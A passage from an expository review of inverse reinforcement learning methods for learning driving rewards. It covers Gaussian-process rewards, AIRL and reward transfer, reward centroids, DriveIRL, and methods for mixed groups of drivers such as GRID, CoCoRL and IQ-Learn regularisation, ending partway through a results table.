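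In the guard-rail example, a penalty on squared weights split the credit evenly between the lane and the rail. The relevance penalty would instead give the credit to only one of them. The reward would be simpler, but nothing in the formula favours the lane over the rail.

Continuous features are also difficult to handle because the police rule changes abruptly at two car-lengths, while the kernel is better suited to gradual change. The method therefore first passes each continuous value through an S-shaped curve, whose centre and steepness it also learns. The curve enlarges differences between values near its centre and shrinks differences between values far from it.

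### Old highways and new ones

Each test highway was 64 car-lengths long. The learner received 2 to 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each, or 2 to 16 drives by a person. Its features were the car's own speed and lane and the distances to the nearest car, motorcycle, civilian vehicle and police vehicle, measured separately for different lanes and for vehicles in front and behind. Levine and colleagues ran every test with exact distances and again with distances sorted into bins. They repeated each test eight times with different random highways.

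Their score, the expected value difference, is

E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t) | best policy] − E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t) | learned policy]

where r is the true reward and γ the discount factor. The best policy maximises the true reward, and the learned policy maximises the learned one. If the best policy earns 100 on average and the learned policy earns 85, the score is 15, and zero is perfect. The human drivers were trying to follow the police rule, so the researchers could score those tests against the same true reward.

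They computed the score on the highway used for the demonstrations and on four new random highways. With binned distances, the Gaussian-process method did only modestly better than earlier methods on the training highways but much better on the new ones. The earlier methods were the 2010 method and two versions of maximum-entropy learning with a weighted sum. With exact distances, the weighted-sum methods did poorly even on the training highways. Results for the right-lane rule were similar. Human demonstrations gave much the same results as synthetic ones, which suggests that the model of imperfect driving is reasonable.

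Levine and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods learned a reasonable reward for the training highway but expressed it in terms of the wrong features. This could happen because the other vehicles all move at the same speed, so the gaps between them never change. If a civilian motorcycle rides just behind the only police car, its position predicts where the driver slows down as well as the police car's does. It no longer does so on a new highway, where the motorcycle is somewhere else.

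The comparison favours the Gaussian process method in two ways. The synthetic demonstrations came from the same maximum-entropy model that this method assumes, whereas the 2010 method assumes perfect driving. Levine and colleagues also say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums, and that they expect simpler methods to do about as well when good features are already available.

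A later rerun casts more doubt on the size of the advantage. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the 2011 software and settings to compare four methods on the police rule: the Gaussian process, maximum-entropy learning with a weighted sum, and an extended version of each that also learns how random the driver's choices are in different states. On new highways, all four performed about equally well with exact distances, and the extended versions did modestly better with binned distances.

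The extended weighted sum also generally beat the original Gaussian process, even though the weighted sum's reward cannot express the police rule. This may be because it treats the driver's speed near police as more random, which would slow the car on average without changing the reward. The large advantage on new highways therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up, at least with exact distances.

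### No police on the road

The new highways had different arrangements of traffic. Levine and colleagues do not say whether any of them had no police cars, and they report no separate result for that case. The scores do cover open stretches between police cars, where driving fast is the right behaviour, as it would be on a road without police. On such a road, the behaviour favoured by the learned reward depends on how the software records the absence of police.

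With binned distances, each feature records whether a police vehicle is within a certain distance. All of these features are 0 on an empty road, and also when the nearest police vehicle is beyond the furthest bin. The driver goes fast when police are that far away, so if the demonstrations include such stretches, the car will also drive fast on an empty road.

Exact distances are riskier because the software must use a number for "none", as it did for the missing guard rail. Suppose it enters 100, when the training distances were at most 10 car-lengths. Without the S-shaped curve, the kernel's correlation between the empty road and the nearest training situation is then exp(−40.5), or practically zero, even with a relevance of only 0.01.

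The estimate then returns to the prior mean. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, give the standard formulas for the reward at a new point x:

mean = k(x, X) K⁻¹ r

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

X stands for the points with known rewards r, and K holds the kernel values between every pair of them. If only one point is known, with a reward of 5, and the feature's relevance is 1, the estimate falls to 3.0 at a distance of 1, 0.7 at a distance of 2 and 0.06 at a distance of 3. At those distances, the variance rises to 63, 98 and more than 99.9 per cent of its prior value, β.

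On the road with the 100s, every speed therefore has an estimated reward of about zero, which gives the car no incentive to drive fast or slow down. This is still better than the weighted sum in the guard-rail example, which fell to minus 9 per step and made crashing worthwhile.

The S-shaped curve can prevent this. With a centre at 2 car-lengths and a scale of 0.5, it turns a distance of 1 into 0.12 and a distance of 3 into 0.88, while 10 and 100 both become 1.00. An empty road then gets the same value as a road with police 10 car-lengths away, so the car speeds up as it should. Whether the learned curve has this shape depends on the demonstrations.

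A reward of zero does not mean "safe" either. Adding the same constant to every reward in an endless drive changes none of the driver's choices, so the demonstrations can't determine where zero falls. The prior sets the zero point instead, and it keeps rewards fairly close to zero, so an unfamiliar situation gets a roughly average reward. That may be a fair guess for a quiet side road, but it would be far too high for a lane of oncoming traffic, which the simulator doesn't have.

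The right-lane rule has a similar problem. If the software numbers lanes from the left, the right lane of a two-lane road has the number that the middle lane had in training, so the car would speed there.

### Acting cautiously where the reward is uncertain

A Gaussian process gives a variance with each estimate, but the 2011 method uses only the mean. Levine and colleagues propose using the variance to create a "conservative" policy, which would favour high rewards that are fairly certain and avoid situations where the reward is very uncertain. They also propose showing the demonstrator these uncertain situations and asking for more driving there.

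A simple version of the cautious policy would subtract one standard deviation from each estimate. Suppose fast driving on a familiar open road has an estimated reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an unfamiliar situation has an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Their cautious values are 1.7 and minus 2, so the policy chooses the familiar road. But on the road where every police distance reads 100, every speed has a cautious value of minus 2, so the policy has no basis for choosing a speed. Asking for another demonstration makes more sense there.

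The variance can also be low when the reward is wrong. If a police car is the same distance away throughout the demonstrations, its distance explains none of the driver's choices, and the penalty pushes the relevance of that distance to zero. Removing the police then changes neither the estimate nor the variance, so the car continues to drive slowly and the variance doesn't show that the situation is unfamiliar. The formula also treats the rewards at the inducing points as known, although some of these points are random states that no demonstrator visited.

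More informative demonstrations would help with this last weakness. Lee, Choi and Oh developed a Gaussian-process method that also learns from demonstrations of what not to do, because ordinary demonstrations reveal little about situations with low rewards. A recording of someone speeding past a police car, labelled as bad driving, would give direct evidence about a situation that a careful driver avoids.

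Jin and colleagues extended the 2011 method with a deep Gaussian process. One layer turns the original features into new ones, and a second turns those into a reward. This helps when similar situations have very different rewards. In one of their grid worlds, a square is worth 1 if exactly four of the nine dots in and around it are blue, and minus 1 if exactly five are. Changing the colour of one dot can therefore reverse the reward, which the single-layer method handles badly. The deep version did significantly better on new grids of this kind.

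They also tested the police rule, on highways 32 car-lengths long with a top speed three times that of traffic. The deep version came closest to the best policy and had the lowest probability of speeding near police, but the published highway score covers only the training environment. For new environments, their software uses single best estimates of the rewards because the full calculation takes a lot of computation, so it too ignores the uncertainty in those estimates.

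## Reward networks trained against the learner's own behaviour

The Gaussian-process methods still rely on an engineer to choose good features, and they work on small simulated highways whose rules are given to the software. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) wanted to learn rewards for harder control problems, such as making a four-legged robot run, where the effects of the learner's actions aren't specified in advance. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), needs only demonstrations and an environment where the learner can practise.

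### A classifier that supplies the reward

AIRL learns a reward by comparing the demonstrations with the learner's own attempts:

1. Start with an untrained policy and an untrained classifier.
2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Train the classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's.
4. Convert the classifier's output into a reward for each step.
5. Use reinforcement learning to improve the policy under that reward, then go back to step 2.

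As the classifier gets better at spotting differences between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations, the policy gets better at removing them. Generative adversarial networks, which can produce realistic images, train in the same way.

For an action a in state s, the classifier outputs the probability that the step came from the demonstrator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

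Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy picks action a in state s. The program already has this number, so it only has to learn f. The reward in step 4 is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

Suppose that in some state the driver moves right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise stays in lane, while the learner does each half the time. If f has reached log 0.8 for moving right and log 0.2 for staying, the classifier gives moving right a 62 per cent chance of being the driver's action, and staying a 29 per cent chance. The rewards are 0.47 for moving right and minus 0.92 for staying, so the learner moves right more often. If it overshoots to 95 per cent, the rewards become minus 0.17 and 1.39, so it moves right less often. At 80 per cent, both rewards are zero and the classifier gives each action a 50 per cent chance of being the driver's.

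An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses an ordinary classifier. When training succeeds, the classifier outputs 50 per cent for every step, so its output is useless as a reward. AIRL keeps the function f, whose value still differs between actions.

The practice runs also supply examples of crashes, which careful demonstrations lack. An untrained policy crashes often, so the classifier's training data contains many crashes, all labelled as the learner's.

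However, f ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which is little more than the demonstrator's policy in another form. It rewards doing what the demonstrator did, even in an environment where the same action has a different effect. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The function g is the reward to keep, and h absorbs what the paper calls shaping.

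### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds a term to a reward without changing which policy is best. Fu and colleagues build on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who gave every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changed the reward for each step to

r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds a state's potential to the reward when the car enters that state and subtracts it when the car leaves. Over an endless drive, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every drive from the same start by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. It can speed up learning, because a car heading for an exit can receive part of the reward on the way there.

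The problem arises when the learner records a shaped reward as a reward for actions. Fu and colleagues show this with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A or B, the only action leads back to S. The true reward for a step is 1 if it starts in A, −1 if it starts in B and 0 if it starts in S, so the best policy is to always choose a in S.

With potentials of 0 for S, 1 for A and minus 1 for B, and no discounting, the shaped reward is 1 for choosing a, minus 1 for choosing b, and 0 for the steps back. The best policy is the same. Then the environment changes, so that a leads to B and b leads to A:

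| Round trip from S | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original: action a, through A | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Original: action b, through B | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Changed: action a, through B | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Changed: action b, through A | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

An agent with the shaped reward keeps choosing *a* and loses a point of true reward on every trip. A car rewarded for turning the wheel to the right, instead of for being in the right lane, would fail in the same way if a mechanic reversed the steering.

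As with the guard rail, more demonstrations from the original environment would not reveal the problem.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

As a remedy, Fu and colleagues let g depend on the state but not the action. They give two theorems about when such a reward still works after a change in the dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows each action.

The first theorem shows that the learned reward gives the right policy under any dynamics if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, the learned reward leads to the right policy in the training environment, and all states in that environment are linked. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in a single step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

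To see why, suppose the learned reward r′ and the true reward r lead to the same policy in training. Fu and colleagues show that they can then differ only by a shaping term:

r′(s) − r(s) = γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E means the average over possible next states. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If each action has a certain result, all the states that can follow s must have the same potential. Links extend this to every state, so Φ is constant and the two rewards differ by a constant, which changes no choices in an endless drive.

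On a three-lane road where a car can stay in lane or move over by one, the lanes are all linked, because a car in the middle lane can be in any of the three a step later. The three-state example fails the condition because no state can lead to both S and A. A learner there could learn a reward of 2 for S, minus 1 for A and minus 3 for B. Each round trip would still earn the correct total of 1 or minus 1. But if a new environment lets the agent wait in S, it will stay there indefinitely, collecting 2 points a step under the learned reward and none under the true one. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay in the same state during training is one way to create the missing links.

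The second theorem states the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Its proof, the three-state example, shows that a reward tied to actions can fail, but the theorem is too strong as a general statement. If the software computes the shaping term from the state the car actually reaches, the potentials cancel and the reward works under any dynamics, even though it depends on the next state. The advice to avoid tying the reward to actions still stands.

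AIRL finds the right split if each action in a given state has only one possible result, all states are linked, the true reward depends only on the state, and training reaches its optimum. Then g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value of each state (the expected total reward from there onward) plus a constant. This holds because the ideal f is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value, and g and h must match it term by term.

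Rawat and Rust point out that the split is only approximate when transitions are random or the reward depends on actions. They add that economic applications rarely meet the conditions, because preferences there usually depend on actions. In driving, a preference for the right lane or for low speed near police depends only on the state, which includes lane, speed and police distance, but a dislike of hard braking depends on the action unless the state also includes the car's current acceleration.

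### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version that could also use actions learned a shaped reward.

They then ran two transfer tests. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forces it to go around on the left in training and on the right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and the test version has two front legs shrunk and disabled. A simulated expert, trained on the true reward, supplied the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues learned a reward in the original environment, then used it to train a new policy in the changed one. The scores are averages over five runs, measured with the true reward:

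| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward may use actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-trajectory classifier, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Whole-trajectory classifier, may use actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, transferred directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. When the reward could use actions, AIRL did slightly worse than the transferred GAIL policy, because the learned reward favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked.

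The ant result is more modest. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, which no demonstration showed. None of the other learned rewards or policies got it to move forward. But the state-only reward led to a score of 130.3, only 41 per cent of the score from training on the true reward, so some performance was lost, either in the reward itself or in training on it.

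The whole-trajectory classifier, an earlier design, judges complete runs instead of single steps. It did badly on most tasks even without transfer, so its scores here are weak evidence about whether its rewards would transfer if it learned them properly.

In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the reward term g was a linear function of its inputs and only the shaping term h had hidden layers, so the results don't show that a deep network used as g would transfer equally well. They also found that a reward can stop giving the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy on the final reward. To reduce this problem, they kept the learner's attempts from the previous 20 rounds in the classifier's training data.

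Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On standard tests without transfer, AIRL with an unrestricted reward performed about as well as GAIL. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and the state-only version 892. This may be partly because a state-only reward cannot penalise the runner for effort.

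### When the reward can be recovered

Other researchers later used AIRL as a baseline and often found that its rewards transferred poorly. Some suspected that the link condition was the cause. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three states. From the middle state, the agent moves to each of the three with equal probability, and it never leaves either end state once it gets there. They argue that AIRL cannot recover the reward in this example, even though all the states are linked.

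They propose a different condition. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving between states while the expert is in control, and let I be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For n states, the rank of P − I, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, should be n − 1. It can't be higher because each row of P adds up to 1. In their example, the rank is 1 instead of 2.

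Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this condition necessary and sufficient as the discount factor approaches 1. They also prove that large random environments meet it with high probability. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, exactly one singular value of P − I was zero and the others were close to 1, so the rank was clearly n − 1. They conclude that poor transfer must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL.

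This conclusion looks too strong. P averages over the expert's actions, but an observer learns about a reward from the differences between actions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) includes an environment that illustrates the problem, though the paper uses it to make another point. The environment has two states, and the true reward is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Whatever the agent does, the next state is the first one with probability 75 per cent. The states are linked and the rank is n − 1, so the environment passes both tests. But since actions don't affect the next state, the demonstrations fit the opposite of the true reward just as well. Fu and colleagues' first theorem has the same problem when transitions are random, because two actions can lead to the same average potential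 without leading to states of equal potential.

The choice of algorithm affects how well learned rewards transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested AIRL on Fu and colleagues' two tasks, two transfers to a more complicated maze, and an ant with legs twice as long. They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's attempts, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old ones. In all five tests, learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC came close to training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues first attributed this to SAC's bonus for random behaviour and later to noise from reusing old attempts, but neither explanation is as well established as the result itself.

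Demonstrations from a second environment can help when those from a single environment are not enough. Earlier theory required only that the two environments differ in a particular mathematical sense, and assumed perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition is not enough when the number of demonstrations is finite. In their example, one action has a very slight effect in the second environment. This satisfies the condition, but the opposite reward still explains both experts almost perfectly, and it performs badly in a third environment where actions matter.

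They therefore measure how different two environments are instead of only checking that they differ. They guarantee approximate transfer to any dynamics when the demonstrations come from two sufficiently different environments, but only to slightly changed dynamics when they come from one. A preference learned from one car may thus carry over to a slightly heavier car, but a lorry would also need demonstrations under other conditions.

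### An average of the rewards that fit

Fu and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make no such assumption in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They start from the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the demonstrations.

Many methods return an arbitrary member of this set. A more cautious method can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall over all the rewards in the set, but this can be hard to compute and can lead to overly timid behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli choose the policy with the smallest average shortfall. A policy's expected total reward is a sum of step rewards, so its average over many reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. The learner therefore only has to plan with one reward,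 the centroid of the set.

The feasible set is unbounded, so averaging over it requires a boundary. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious boundary, a reward between −1 and 1 for each state and action, favours some policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead limit the values and advantages that a reward produces. An advantage is how much better or worse an action is than the best policy's expected total reward from that state. These limits give every relevant policy equal weight in the training environment.

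For an expert who always takes the best action, the centroid is then 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In unvisited states, the algorithm gives every action the same reward. For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, the centroid is log π_E(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

That second formula is the f that AIRL learns without the state-only restriction. Fu and colleagues rejected this unrestricted form because it can fail when the dynamics change. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this, but defend the formula as the choice that minimises average error when nothing more is known. In the three-state example, the centroid for an expert who always takes the best action still favours action a after the swap, leading the agent to B. An expert who likes state A behaves identically in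 the original environment to one who likes taking action a, and the average does not distinguish between them.

In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, they reversed the effect of the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The new policy replayed the expert's actions in the places the expert had visited, as far as the new environment allowed. That seems a poor guess at what a driver who keeps right wants, because most people who steer right want to be further right. Replaying the actions makes more sense if the demonstrator cares about the actions themselves, such as steering gently.

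The method needs no practice runs to estimate the reward. For an expert who always makes the same choice in a given state, the estimate is exact once the demonstrations cover every state the expert visits. So far the method works only when software can list all the states in a table, which rules out camera images and most realistic traffic.

### Changed dynamics and missing cues

On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine describe their transfer tests as cases where the reward function stays the same and only the dynamics change, such as when a wall moves but the goal remains. Moving to a road without police is different because the car may meet states that never occurred in training.

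The transfer theorems do not cover such states. They establish that the learned and true rewards differ by a constant across states that the training environment links together. If a police car was in view throughout training, no state without police is linked to the states seen in training, so the learned reward there can take any value. Villin and colleagues point out more generally that demonstrations, however many there are, give no information about rewards in states the agent cannot reach. AIRL's practice runs don't help either, since they take place in the same environment.

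Restricting the reward to states also does not solve the guard-rail problem. The lane and the distance to the rail are both properties of the state, so on the original road a reward for either one satisfies the first theorem.

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) report in *ConTraIRL* that reward transfer is unreliable when a new task combines dynamics and a goal that never appeared together in training. Their method trains separate networks to represent the dynamics and the goal, so that a reward can combine them in new ways. With limited supervision from the new setting, it outperformed earlier methods on simulated control and robotics tasks. To separate the lane from the rail in this way, a designer would still need training data in which the two vary independently.

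For the police rule, the theory suggests training on a road that includes long stretches without police and lets the car drive between these and the policed stretches. States with no police nearby are then linked to the others, so the reward there is also correct under the theorem's remaining conditions. A road with no police at all then contains only familiar states, as long as the software records "no police" in the same way as "police far away".

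## Rewards learned from real and mixed groups of drivers

Most of the demonstrations described so far came from simulators, with one driver or one rule at a time. Recorded traffic is harder to learn from. A real car can take infinitely many paths, so software cannot compute Z in the maximum-entropy model by summing over all of them. The recordings also include many drivers, who may have different preferences.

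### A separate reward for each driver

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Lv and Wu, 2020) uses 15 minutes of morning traffic data from NGSIM, a public dataset. The data give the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles on 640 metres of US Highway 101, ten times a second.

To make Z manageable, they assume that a driver chooses from a limited number of plans for the next five seconds, so Z becomes a sum over those plans. The software generates each plan by combining a target lane (the current one or a neighbouring one) with a target speed within 7 metres per second of the current speed. A smooth polynomial curve connects the car's present state to each target.

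A recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to a plan that the driver rejected. Huang and colleagues therefore run each candidate plan in a simulator, where the other vehicles follow their recorded paths until another vehicle cuts in too close ahead of them. A standard car-following model then makes them brake. The software discards plans that crash or leave the road.

The reward is a weighted sum of seven features: deviation from the desired speed, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), risk from the vehicle in front, risk from the vehicle behind, and the speed that other vehicles lose because of the driver. Front risk is exp(−h²), where h is the time gap in seconds. It is 0.37 at one second and 0.0001 at three, so an empty road has almost the same value as a road with a car far ahead. This avoids the out-of-range problem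 of the missing guard rail, as long as the software records "no car" as a distant car. The lane itself is not a feature, so the method can't represent a driver who simply likes the right lane.

Huang and colleagues took the three most probable candidates and measured the error as the distance from the end of the closest one to the driver's actual position. Across 100 vehicles, the average error was 1.75 metres with a separate reward for each driver, 24 per cent lower than the 2.31 metres with one shared reward. Hand-tuned models of car-following and lane changing had an error of 3.60 metres.

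The advantage of personal rewards is probably smaller than this. Each vehicle spends only 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded stretch, but the researchers cut its recording into 50 five-second segments, so the segments must overlap. In a separate held-out test, they trained each personal reward on 30 randomly chosen segments and tested it on the other 20, many of which share moments with the training segments. The error was 1.82 metres. The shared reward had an error of 2.33 metres, but it was tested on 50 vehicles that were not in its training data. Training on the first 40 seconds of each drive and testing on the rest would be a fairer way to check whether a personal reward captures a lasting preference.

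### From predicting traffic to driving in it

A system called DriveIRL uses the same idea of scoring a limited set of candidates, but with a neural network as the reward and a real car to drive. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. It plans in three stages:

1. **Generate.** A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the planned route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
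2. **Filter.** A safety check imagines that the car follows a trajectory for one second and then brakes firmly, while every other vehicle brakes hard. It rejects the trajectory if the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres.
3. **Rank.** The reward network scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the best one.

The network has about 88,700 parameters. Its inputs include time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead, jerk and how closely the trajectory obeys the speed limit. Training raises the probability of the candidate closest to what the expert did, and this candidate must have passed the safety filter. When the researchers left out that condition, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

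The filter limits the damage a wrong reward can do, because it should remove trajectories that lead to a collision before the network can score them highly. In replays of recorded traffic, DriveIRL had a collision rate of 0.1 per cent with the filter and 0.3 per cent without it, compared with 0.5 per cent for a standard car-following model. It also stayed about twice as close to the human driver's path as that model did.

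On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter. The safety operator took over where the test rules required it, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. These drives show that a learned reward can rank trajectories well enough for heavy traffic, but they are too short to show that the filter helped on the road. At the unfiltered rate of two undesired behaviours per 8.8 miles, a 6.9-mile drive would have none about a fifth of the time.

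The road test also provides little evidence about lane and behaviour preferences. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed all lane changes from the training data so that the network would learn to follow traffic within a lane. The operator had to take over to yield to emergency vehicles, so the reward was not tested on that cue.

### Two drivers who disagree

A shared reward works best when people want roughly the same thing. Suppose a learner pools recordings of two drivers on an empty three-lane road, one who always keeps left and one who always keeps right. The result depends on how the reward represents lanes:

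- With a separate weight for each lane, left and right come out equally good and the middle comes out worse. The car has no reason to choose one side over the other.
- With a single weight on the lane number, from 1 to 3, the weight is zero, because the drivers' average lane is 2 and so is that of a car choosing lanes at random. Every lane is equally good.
- With a preferred position and a fixed penalty on the squared distance from it, the best fit is the middle lane, where neither driver ever went.

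None of these rewards describes either driver, and more recordings of the same two people would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Behavioural cloning has the same problem if it predicts the average position.

Fitting a separate reward to each driver avoids this, but even a preference everyone shares, such as avoiding crashes, must then be learned separately from each person's data. It also provides no reward for a passenger with no recordings. Three recent methods try to learn from the whole group without averaging conflicting preferences.

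### What the drivers have in common

General Reward Inference and Disentanglement (GRID) splits each driver's reward into a part that all drivers share and a part specific to that driver. Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, write it as

R_p(s, a) = R_g(s, a) + R_s(s, a, ω_p)

where p is the driver, R_g is the general reward, R_s is the specific reward and ω_p is a short list of numbers identifying the driver. Two networks learn the two parts, and training pushes their sum toward the driver's total reward. A third network has to work out ω_p from the state, the action and the predicted total, which encourages the specific part to carry information about the individual.

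This alone doesn't determine the split between general and specific rewards, because the specific network could represent the whole reward and leave the general reward at zero. GRID therefore makes the specific network much smaller and adds a training term that favours a large general reward. When Chang and colleagues removed both restrictions in a simple test, the general reward collapsed to zero.

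Their driving test used a simulated four-lane highway, with lanes numbered 0 to 3. Three artificial drivers all earned reward for speed and lost it for crashing, but each preferred a different lane: 0, 1 or 2. The researchers then trained a new policy on the general reward alone, and compared it with behavioural cloning and AIRL trained on the mixed demonstrations:

| Method | Steps survived | Lane 0 | Lane 1 | Lane 2 | Lane 3 |
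|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 31.7 | 24% | 36% | 26% | 15% |
| AIRL | 30.4 | 22% | 38% | 29% | 12% |
| GRID | 37.9 | 19% | 29% | 30% | 22% |

Cloning and AIRL tended toward lane 1, the middle of the three preferred lanes. GRID came closer to using all four lanes equally. It also survived longer than the original drivers, who averaged 33 steps.

Each policy then had to learn a new task, which was to prefer lane 3, a lane no demonstrator had wanted. Chang and colleagues report that GRID followed this preference 28 per cent more than cloning did. However, they divide the steps in lane 3 by the maximum length of a drive, so a car also scores higher by not crashing. GRID spent 37 per cent of the steps it actually drove in lane 3, and cloning spent 34 per cent. That difference is well within the noise, so GRID's advantage here comes mostly from staying on the road longer.

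A more serious limit is that GRID needs each driver's reward as an input. In the highway test it was given the true rewards, while cloning and AIRL were given only behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting the reward. With human drivers, another method would have to infer the rewards first, and its errors would carry over into GRID's results. For example, if all three drivers had always driven beside the same guard rail, the inferred rewards could all wrongly favour staying near it, and GRID could treat that error as a shared goal.

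The split also doesn't determine the zero point of either reward, because adding a constant to the general reward and subtracting it from the specific reward leaves the total unchanged. Chang and colleagues rescale the general reward to run from −1 to 1 before training on it, so that it isn't negative at every step. In the guard-rail example, a reward that was always negative made crashing worthwhile.

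### Limits that every driver respects

Drivers may also share rules that they won't break for any gain. A reward penalty is a poor way to express such a rule. For example, a 5-point penalty for speeding stops a car from speeding when arriving early is worth 3 points, but not when it is worth 8.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, learn constraints instead of rewards. Their method, CoCoRL, assumes that every demonstrator is safe, but doesn't need to know any demonstrator's reward. It describes each demonstrator by feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng did, and assumes that each constraint sets a maximum for a weighted sum of those expectations.

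Suppose a driver who turns left follows too closely 4 per cent of the time, and one who turns right does so 1 per cent of the time. If both are within the unknown limit, so is any rate between 1 and 4 per cent. With many features, the same argument applies to every weighted average of the demonstrators' feature expectations. These averages form a region called the convex hull. The car can pursue any new goal, provided its feature expectations stay inside the hull.

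The method can be oddly strict. It doesn't encode that following too closely is bad, so in this example it would also rule out a car that never does it. It can also fail when something present in every demonstration is absent. If police presence is a feature and police were nearby for between 10 and 30 per cent of every demonstration, no drive on a road without police falls inside the hull. A designer could avoid this by using "speeding near police" as the feature instead. That feature would be zero for every law-abiding demonstrator and on a road without police, where the car would be free to speed.

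Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection. They learned limits from cars turning left and right, then rewarded the car for going straight. In another test, they learned the limits among very defensive drivers and applied them among very aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe in both tests and, with about 200 demonstrations, also earned high rewards. The inverse reinforcement learning methods usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other vehicles, especially when the goal changed.

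Some of CoCoRL's safety came from the car standing still before the intersection whenever the planner found no policy inside the hull. The demonstrations were also synthetic and safe by design. Real traffic includes reckless drivers, and demonstrations from even one of them would expand the hull to include some of that driver's behaviour.

### Choosing one style from the mixture

GRID and CoCoRL are methods for finding what drivers have in common. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, instead lets a designer choose which of the drivers' conflicting styles the car should have. It builds on IQ-Learn, which learns the long-term value of each action from demonstrations and calculates the reward from those values.

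The designer writes two scores, one for the car's own progress and one for its effect on other vehicles, and sets an angle α that combines them:

target = cos(α) × own progress + sin(α) × effect on others

At 0 degrees the target reward counts only the car's own progress, at 90 degrees only its effect on others, and at 45 degrees both equally. Training fits the whole mixed dataset but adds a penalty on the squared difference between the learned reward and a scaled version of this target. The demonstrations are meant to teach the car how to drive, and the target is meant to set the balance between its own progress and its effect on others, which differs across the demonstrations.

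For the main test, Koev trained artificial experts at the three angles and mixed their demonstrations in equal parts. All the learned policies below come from that same mixture, at a simulated intersection:

| Policy | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no target | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Learned, 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Expert, 0° | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Learned, 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
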